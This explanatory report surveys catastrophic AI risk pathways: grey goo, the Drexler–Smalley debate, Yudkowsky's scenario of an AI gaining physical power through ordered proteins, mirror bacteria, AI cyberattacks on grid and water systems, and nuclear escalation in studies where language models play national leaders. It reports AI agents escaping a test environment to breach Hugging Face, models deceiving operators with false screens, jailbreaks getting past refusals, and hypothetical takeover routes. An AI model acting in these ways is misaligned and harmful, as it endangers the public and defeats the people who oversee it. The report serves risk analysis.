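The tightest limit in Freitas's analysis is waste heat. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. If the surface must stay at or below a temperature T, the last doubling takes at least:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat released by that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The denominator is the rate at which the Earth can radiate heat beyond what it absorbs from the Sun. At 27°C, about 19 degrees above Freitas's baseline, the last doubling would take nearly four months.

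A replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds could in theory reach 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter, in under two hours if people released it in enough places. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months if the surface had to stay at 27°C, because the heat from replication would limit its speed. A slower version that warmed the Earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months for the last doubling alone, according to Freitas's table. He concludes that satellites could detect the heat early enough for people to respond.

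Two of his other results are less comforting. Machines that wasted a thousand times less energy could finish the last doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling the material they feed on, though he knew of no design that efficient. He also considers "gray dust", which would float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. By his figures, it could block out the sun two days after release. The dimming would reach a detectable 1% only three and a half hours before that, though better dust monitors might give more warning.

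Freitas's defence against the dust is a fleet of non-replicating robots, carrying microscopic nets and launched from a million sites. In a mailing-list reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) welcomed the hard numbers but had several concerns. One was that Freitas compared extremely advanced defenders with attackers less efficient than green plants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) quoted this objection in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* and agreed with Finney. The objection is sound because the analysis shows that crude replicators would be slow and easy to see, but not that a defence would exist in time.

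### Drexler and Smalley

All these calculations assume that someone can build an assembler. The best-known denial that this is possible came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he wrote that such robots would "never" appear.

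Smalley gave two reasons why a molecular assembler would not work. To control a reaction, it would have to manage several atoms at once, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes that letter and three others. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler could bring reactive molecules together without gripping each atom, as enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside cells, already do.

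Smalley answered that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, since each contains several atoms. He added that real enzymes would need water, and that machines working in water could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. Without water, he said, Drexler would be relying on a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

Drexler denied that the design contained enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together in a controlled environment. Atoms inside a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Keeping molecules apart until they are meant to react prevents most unwanted reactions. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes.

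In the last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought very few reactions would work reliably. He also complained that Drexler had frightened children. He said that in nearly half of the 30 school essays he had read for a talk, the students assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most of the students were deeply worried.

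Smalley's claim about water was weak. Chemists carry out precise reactions in dry solvents, and some enzymes work in them too. Drexler wrote in June 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Smalley's last objection was much harder to answer, because he asked for a list of reactions that worked and Drexler could offer only calculations. In 2003, a Japanese team led by Noriaki Oyabu used the tip of a microscope to mechanically pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in place. By comparison, Drexler's replicator would need to perform about a billion operations in under 17 minutes.

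Even if Smalley's objections were all correct, they would not rule out artificial replicators. Freitas and Merkle point out that the objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication, which bacteria do in water.

### Factories that stay put

Drexler himself later played down the runaway replicator. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Its message, as Drexler (2004) summarised it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, is that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves.

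A free-living replicator has to find raw materials, break them down, power itself and carry its own instructions, all inside a machine smaller than a cell. In a factory, thousands of devices can share one power supply, one computer and a stream of purified ingredients. Production can still grow exponentially, because one factory can make the parts for another. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a system meant to be able to duplicate itself, but which would stop if someone turned off the gas or electricity.

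This makes an accident much less likely, since nobody would have a commercial reason to add the abilities that make a replicator dangerous, but it offers little protection from someone who wants those abilities. Freitas had also concluded that building replicators able to consume the biosphere would almost certainly require a long, deliberate effort. The remaining dangers are therefore misuse and an AI system pursuing its own goal.

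### How the idea entered AI risk

Yudkowsky has used molecular machines to illustrate the second of these for more than a decade. In a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong, he imagines a superintelligent AI looking for the fastest way to gain power in the physical world. It works out how proteins fold, designs its own and emails their DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order. Someone mixes the resulting proteins, which form an artificial ribosome that takes its instructions from sound. The ribosome builds a second generation of machines, which build a third, which make machines out of diamondoid.

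The route needs only a few human helpers, who might not know what they were making, and replication does the rest.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky called the final product "diamondoid bacteria". They would live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He expected such machines to outmatch real bacteria because the bonds in diamond are much stronger than the forces that hold proteins in shape. He described this as a lower bound on what a superintelligent AI could do, and thought it could probably do better.

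Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on the nanotechnology example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their illustrative story, the AI first spreads an engineered disease and makes people dependent on its help. Advanced molecular machines come later. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the story is not a prediction.

### The case against diamondoid bacteria

The most detailed critique of the example is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to date from a September 2021 post by Yudkowsky, and a search of the scientific literature found no use of it. Scientists have, however, studied diamondoid mechanosynthesis, and titotal examines how far they got.

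The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis with diamond, use it to build complex structures, run many such processes in parallel, and then make a factory. They expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the group listed was theoretical or computational. Two decades of calculation had not produced a working first stage. However, the project had much less money than it wanted, so its failure is weak evidence about what is physically possible.

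Other physical objections apply to any machine meant to outdo living cells. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a microscopic machine cannot melt material as a 3D printer does, because heat spreads too quickly at that scale for one part to stay much hotter than the next. Shortages of rare ingredients would also limit its replication, as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae.

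Many LessWrong readers replied that titotal had examined what human researchers could do soon, while the dispute was about what a superintelligent AI could do. One wrote that simulations that take weeks would not stop a patient AI. Another, however, suggested that an AI might need much more computing power to invent nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to get that computing power.

Several readers defended diamondoid bacteria as only an example of what a superior intelligence might find. One compared the warning to a prediction that a saboteur will sink a ship, and argued that proving he can't blow up the boilers doesn't show the ship is safe, because the prediction didn't depend on that method. A critic answered that people had chosen the boilers as their clearest example. If ten such examples proved impossible, the critic argued, confidence in the prediction ought to fall, so the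 failure of one should lower it a little.

The critic is right that people cannot treat an example as evidence when it looks plausible and dismiss it as irrelevant when it doesn't. But titotal's evidence is mostly about time and difficulty. It weakens the claim that an AI could go from an email to a world-destroying machine quickly and with few failed experiments. It has less bearing on whether an AI could defeat humanity by other means, which titotal did not claim to have disproved.

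### Proteins and DNA machines in the laboratory

Scientists have made much more progress on the first step of Yudkowsky's route than on the later ones. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and software can now design proteins that don't exist in nature. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported designing enzymes that break a chemical bond in a multistep reaction.

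Other researchers build moving machines from DNA. In 2018 a team in Munich made an arm about 25 nanometres long that electric fields could turn within milliseconds. In 2017 researchers at New York University reported small DNA structures that copied themselves, but only when the scientists supplied ready-made pieces and exposed them to cycles of heat and ultraviolet light.

These results make protein machines more believable than they were in 1986, but they fall far short of the artificial ribosome that Yudkowsky's route needs. That ribosome would have to follow a long program and build something other than protein. Each attempt to make one would also involve physical experiments.

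### Mirror bacteria

One LessWrong reader argued that highly engineered bacteria could do the harm without diamondoid technology. The nearest real concern of this kind is the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

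In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and cut up their proteins with enzymes that fit only the natural form. Both defences might fail against a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

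A mirror organism could grow more slowly because it could not digest many natural nutrients. But it could use some, such as glycerol, that have no left- or right-handed form, and genetic engineers could give it ways to use others. Some antibiotics might still work against it. No mirror organism exists to test, so the evidence for the danger comes from experiments on mirror molecules and from what biologists know about immunity.

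The scientists thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts. But a mirror bacterium is much less speculative than a diamondoid one, because natural bacteria already show that the design works. Chemists have also begun to make the parts. In 2022, Ting Zhu's laboratory in China produced a mirror enzyme that could make long strands of mirror RNA, including the RNA parts of a ribosome.

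The 38 scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support such work, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, stopped her own work towards a mirror cell. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, but neither its call nor the scientists' recommendations are binding.

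Both the warning and the proposed moratorium allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed what the limits on permitted work should be. The mirror ribosome is the hardest case because it would make such drugs much easier to produce but is also one of the main parts a mirror bacterium would need.

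## Attacks on power, water and other infrastructure

Electricity, clean water, fuel and hospital care all depend on computers, so someone who breaks into the right ones can do physical damage from another continent, without a laboratory. Chin notes that AI systems could in theory carry out the whole attack without human involvement. He adds that the harm depends on the target. Stopping a city's water pumps could injure people directly, unlike copying a company's files. Past attacks on infrastructure have cost billions of dollars but killed few people, if any. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to keep essential services down for much longer, and for far more people, than any so far.

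### From a computer to a machine

Utilities run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) runs the machinery. Its sensors measure pressure or voltage, its controllers open valves and switches, and operators monitor the equipment on screens in a control room. An attack that does physical harm usually goes through five stages.

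1. Entry: the attacker gets into an ordinary office computer or a supplier's account.
2. Reach: the attacker finds a way from the office network into the control systems.
3. Disruption: the attacker stops equipment, misuses it, or hides its real condition from the operators.
4. Cascade: services that depend on the equipment fail in turn.
5. Recovery: staff regain control, repair any damage and restart.

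Well-run utilities keep the systems that control machinery (operational technology, or OT) separate from their office IT, so an intruder can get into the office network but no further. In May 2026 the security company Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-management system as a route towards the machinery, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

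Attackers can also cause a shutdown without tampering with the machinery. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about five days.

Lasting damage to machines is rarer. In a US government test in 2007, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Its makers, whom most researchers believe to be the United States and Israel, had to learn in detail how that one plant worked.

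### How a local failure spreads

When one line on a power grid fails, its current shifts at once to the others. Suppose five lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a load of 375. If one fails, the other four carry about 94 each and the power stays on. If the load is 425, the same failure pushes the other four to about 106 each, and automatic switches disconnect them before they overheat. A grid can therefore work normally even when a single fault would make it collapse.

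A failure of this kind hit the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. A software fault silenced the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The operators did not realise how serious the situation was and did not reduce the load. Soon after 4 p.m. another major line disconnected under the strain, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across eight states and Ontario. It shut down more than 260 power plants and left about 50 million people without electricity. Cleveland's water pumps also stopped. Some areas waited four days for power, and investigators estimated the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. They found no evidence of an attack, but an attacker could deliberately hide similar problems from operators by falsifying their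 screens.

The automatic switches that spread the blackout also protected the equipment, so power came back within days. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds and had most of it back by the next morning.

Chin classifies cyber offence as linear, but his account of cascading failures fits a power grid better. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in unforeseen ways. This makes the damage hard to predict for both attacker and defender.

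### What past incidents cost

| Incident | Cause | What stopped | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Attack on three regional power companies | Power for about 225,000 customers | Up to about six hours | No agreed figure |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Attack on one transmission substation | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour | No agreed figure |
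| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malware aimed at Ukraine that spread worldwide | Shipping, drug manufacturing, offices | Days to weeks | About $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |

In the first Ukrainian attack, the intruders had been inside the power companies' networks for months. Workers restored power by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. The 2016 attackers used more automated software. Dragos later argued that they had also tried and failed to cause lasting damage when the operators restored power.

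NotPetya reached companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then copied itself from computer to computer. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days.

The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. The company withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta needed about five days to recover.

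The two costliest incidents spread because huge numbers of computers ran the same software. The attacks on the Ukrainian grid reached physical equipment, but they took a long time to prepare and caused short, local outages. Industrial equipment varies from site to site, so an attack that works at one substation may fail at another. Until now, attackers have been able to disrupt many organisations at once or interfere with machinery at a few. They have not been able to interfere with machinery at hundreds of sites at once. AI could change this by adapting an attack to each site.

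### From days without power to mass death

Short blackouts kill people. One study attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout. In February 2021, more than 4.5 million Texas homes lost power during a severe freeze, many of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, and an independent estimate was about 700. The operators of the Texas grid said it had been minutes from a complete collapse that could have lasted weeks or months.

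A longer outage would become deadlier as reserves ran out. Batteries at mobile phone masts last for hours, and hospital generators often have fuel for only a few days. Without working pumps, taps run dry, sewage backs up, and petrol stations cannot refuel the lorries that bring food. Patients who depend on dialysis or refrigerated insulin would die first.

The best modern evidence about a long blackout comes from Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over roughly six months. A Harvard-led household survey put the toll at about 4,600 by the end of 2017, with a range from about 800 to 8,500. The first estimate is about 0.09% of the island's roughly 3.3 million people. At that rate, a million deaths would require a similar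 disaster affecting 1.1 billion people. At the top of the survey's range, it would take almost 390 million, more than the population of the United States.

These comparisons could be wrong in either direction. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the blackout did not cause all the deaths. But ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico food, fuel and generators from places that still had power, and a continent without electricity might get much less help.

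The most quoted estimate of deaths from a national blackout is far higher, at up to 90% of Americans within a year. It concerns an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the country that could damage electronics over a vast area. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which about 90% of the population dies. He asked William Graham, the chairman of a commission on such attacks, whether this was realistic. Graham thought it was in the correct range, reasoning that a rural economy might support about 30 million people. He also said nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of such a large country.

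Graham's answer was a rough judgement about a scenario in a novel, and he did not calculate how quickly food would run out or repair crews could work. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded that a pulse could black out a region but probably not the whole country. Former members of the commission disputed its findings. In any case, a cyberattack would not instantly damage electronics across a continent.

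In 2015, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario closer to a cyberattack. Malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the northeastern United States without power, some of them for weeks. The economic loss ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Lloyd's expected extra deaths as health and safety systems failed, but its scenario is far less severe than the collapse that Graham accepted as realistic.

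A cyberattack alone would probably kill a million people only if it cut power across a very large area for weeks or months and relief efforts also failed. Attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes a year or more to replace, such as large transformers, or keep undoing the repairs. A smaller attack could contribute to a catastrophe if it came during a war or a pandemic, or if it started a war, for instance by disrupting nuclear command systems. It is much harder to imagine infrastructure attacks causing extinction, because about 700 million people already live without electricity at home. An AI system pursuing its own goal would also need electricity, so it would have a reason to keep part of the grid running.

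### What AI models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average.

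AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, which imitates an industrial control system, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a better sign of progress. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure revealed little about how well it could handle machinery.

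Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models met all eight attack goals the company had set, Help Net Security reported in October. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. One model found that it could command the controllers while showing false information on the operators' screens. The models needed human approval before taking any physical action. They mostly used methods that skilled engineers already know, but a single run did work that would once have taken several specialists days.

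Planning an attack is easier than carrying it out. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against water and power systems in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes left out essential steps or relied on access they did not have. Frenos also did not show that they could carry out attacks without human direction.

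OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the first time an OpenAI model had received it. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. Astra had broken through the defences of a web browser and an operating system that both had extra protection. The evidence OpenAI described did not include an attack on a power station or waterworks.

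*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

On 1 December AISI announced that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten a hardened company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A hundred such runs would cost about $17,000,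 so computing costs would stop few attackers.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. The incident showed that AI agents can compromise a real organisation when nobody has told them to, but it is not evidence that they could get into industrial control systems or cause a blackout.

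### What test networks leave out

Most ranges are easier than real targets. AISI's two earlier ranges were small and undefended, and the models began with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. The December range had automated protection, but no human or AI team responded to alerts, and AISI had switched off some Windows defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off the models' own safeguards.

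Whether the attacker is noticed matters a great deal in a real attack. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026), published in June, also found that AI systems left warning signals when they faced defences. Newer models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded at 52% of evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. But detection helps only if someone can act on the alarm within minutes.

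The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the December result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

Attackers can already disrupt infrastructure without better AI. Over about six months in 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. They show that some utilities are much easier targets than the hardened networks on which researchers now test the strongest models.

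### Defenders with the same tools

A model that can attack a network can also find weaknesses for the owner to repair. In April 2026 Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview with a group of technology companies before any wider release. POWER's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system often used for firewalls. AISI used several models to test its own systems, and all of them found problems worth fixing. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has limited early access, offering Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it plans to extend them to more defenders.

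This head start is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once developers release an open-weight model, they cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. In a test by NIST, the American standards institute, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step range in one of ten attempts. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

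Safeguards on closed models also leave gaps. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get round its restrictions, so about one in twelve succeeded. OpenAI can watch for repeated attempts and stop suspicious accounts, as long as the attacker is using its service.

Power and water companies will find it harder than most to use the head start. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, but many utilities run control systems that are decades old, and installing an update can mean stopping the plant. If a model finds a thousand flaws, an attacker can start using them immediately, while the owner still has to fix them one by one.

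Some defences work even when nobody can update the software. In Booz Allen's laboratory, separating the networks slowed the models, and a local setting on one motor stopped them from starting it remotely, at least on that run. Ukraine's engineers could restore power by hand in 2015 because they still had switches within reach and knew how to use them. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes training in which 16 teams of defenders protect real power-generation equipment during a live attack.

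AI could also speed up recovery. American national laboratories have built a model of the electricity grid that ran calculations 4,000 times faster in demonstrations than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). Faster calculations could help operators decide which lines to reconnect first. But crews would still have to replace any burnt-out transformers, which can take manufacturers years to deliver.

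## Nuclear weapons and escalation

Nine countries already hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe just by making their use more likely. A government could give a machine the authority to launch. False or manipulated information could convince leaders that an attack had begun. Or AI could speed up a crisis until nobody had time to question a warning. In the last two cases a person would still give the order, so a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would not prevent them.

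### From warning to launch

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country aims to fire its missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, so it has only those minutes to act. In the United States, the process has four stages.

1. Warning: satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground pick up the missiles some minutes later.
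2. Assessment: officers judge whether the signals show a real attack.
3. Decision: officers brief the president, who alone can order a launch and may have less than ten minutes to choose.
4. Transmission: the military sends a coded order, and crews check that it is genuine before they fire.

Computers already do much of the work at the warning stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the American systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 interview in War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority for the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it is also bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. But ordinary intelligence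 also matters in a nuclear crisis, because it shapes what leaders believe about an enemy before any alarm sounds.

The closest known system to a machine with launch authority is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system that Russia is believed to have kept. One of the former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* cites it as evidence that the issue is not new. By most accounts, Perimeter could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, but only if someone had switched it on beforehand and a crew in a bunker cooperated. Such a system has a rational purpose, because leaders who trust that their country will strike back even if they die have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. Removing the crew would make retaliation more certain but leave nobody to notice a mistake.

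### The 1983 false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. They soon reported four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to report an attack.

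Petrov judged the alarm to be false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the satellite system because it was new. Ground radar also showed nothing after several minutes. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov stopped the false warning at the assessment stage, before it reached people who would have had less time and less knowledge of the equipment. He is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but he had no power to launch anything, and the officers and leaders above him might also have doubted the warning.

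Programmers could build some of Petrov's reasoning into software, for example by requiring radar confirmation or by treating a five-missile attack as suspicious. But they would have to think of each rule in advance, and his distrust of the warning system would be harder to automate. He also needed time. If radar confirmation takes several minutes, a procedure that skips it to save time also loses the evidence it would have provided.

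### Better warning

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it would recognise false alarms more reliably than the computers of 1983. A hypothetical example shows how much this could help. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a real attack comes once a century. Over 100 years, the system would give about 37 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 3% chance of being real.

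If AI cut false alarms by 90%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise substantially, to about one in five. Most alarms would still be false, but officers who rarely saw a false alarm might be less inclined to doubt the next one.

A second, independent warning system would help much more. If radar also gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both systems would give false alarms on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. An alarm from both would have about a 96% chance of being real. This advantage disappears if one AI program interprets the data from both systems and makes the same mistake with each.

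In November 1979, a training exercise got into live American warning computers and appeared as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. An attacker who fed false data into a warning system would rely on nobody making that check.

AI also has very few real examples to learn from, since no country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers have to train it on missile tests, space launches and simulations, which may not include anything as unusual as the sunlight that a Soviet warning system mistook for missiles in 1983.

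Faster analysis could still help leaders decide more calmly. If AI shortened the assessment by three minutes, a president could spend those minutes questioning the result. But this benefit would be lost if planners used the saved time to launch sooner.

Better information can also make a first strike more tempting. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns about "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. AI could help predict a launch and find the equipment to disable. A government that feared such an attack would have a reason to fire early. It would have the same reason if AI could locate its submarines, which countries rely on to survive a first strike.

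AI is most likely to steady decisions when it checks sensors for faults or gives a separate second opinion. A single program that combines all the evidence into one confident verdict is riskier, even if it is more accurate on a typical day.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested how large language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

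In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in longer contests between two rival nuclear powers, each led by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded each level of escalation.

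| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. But his scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so this figure may include games in which a model threatened strategic strikes without using any nuclear weapons.

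All-out war happened three times, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Under this rule, each nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. The opponent saw the result but was not told it was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear moves made opponents back down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but it escalated much further in games with a deadline and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

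The game's rules may explain part of this behaviour. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that never backed down may have been playing to win. The briefings also described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Some of Gemini's remarks about its own "bravado" repeat that description almost word for word, so they are weak evidence that it devised a strategy itself. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style whichever country it led.

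*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a simpler game to test the effect of language. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose rival had only conventional forces. Launching guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. When the country was about to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

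A further test showed that the language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, it had launched in only 40% of English runs, so adding a one-sentence instruction to reason in English, which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, more than doubled the rate.

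*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, used written scenarios rather than a game. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, then asked eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

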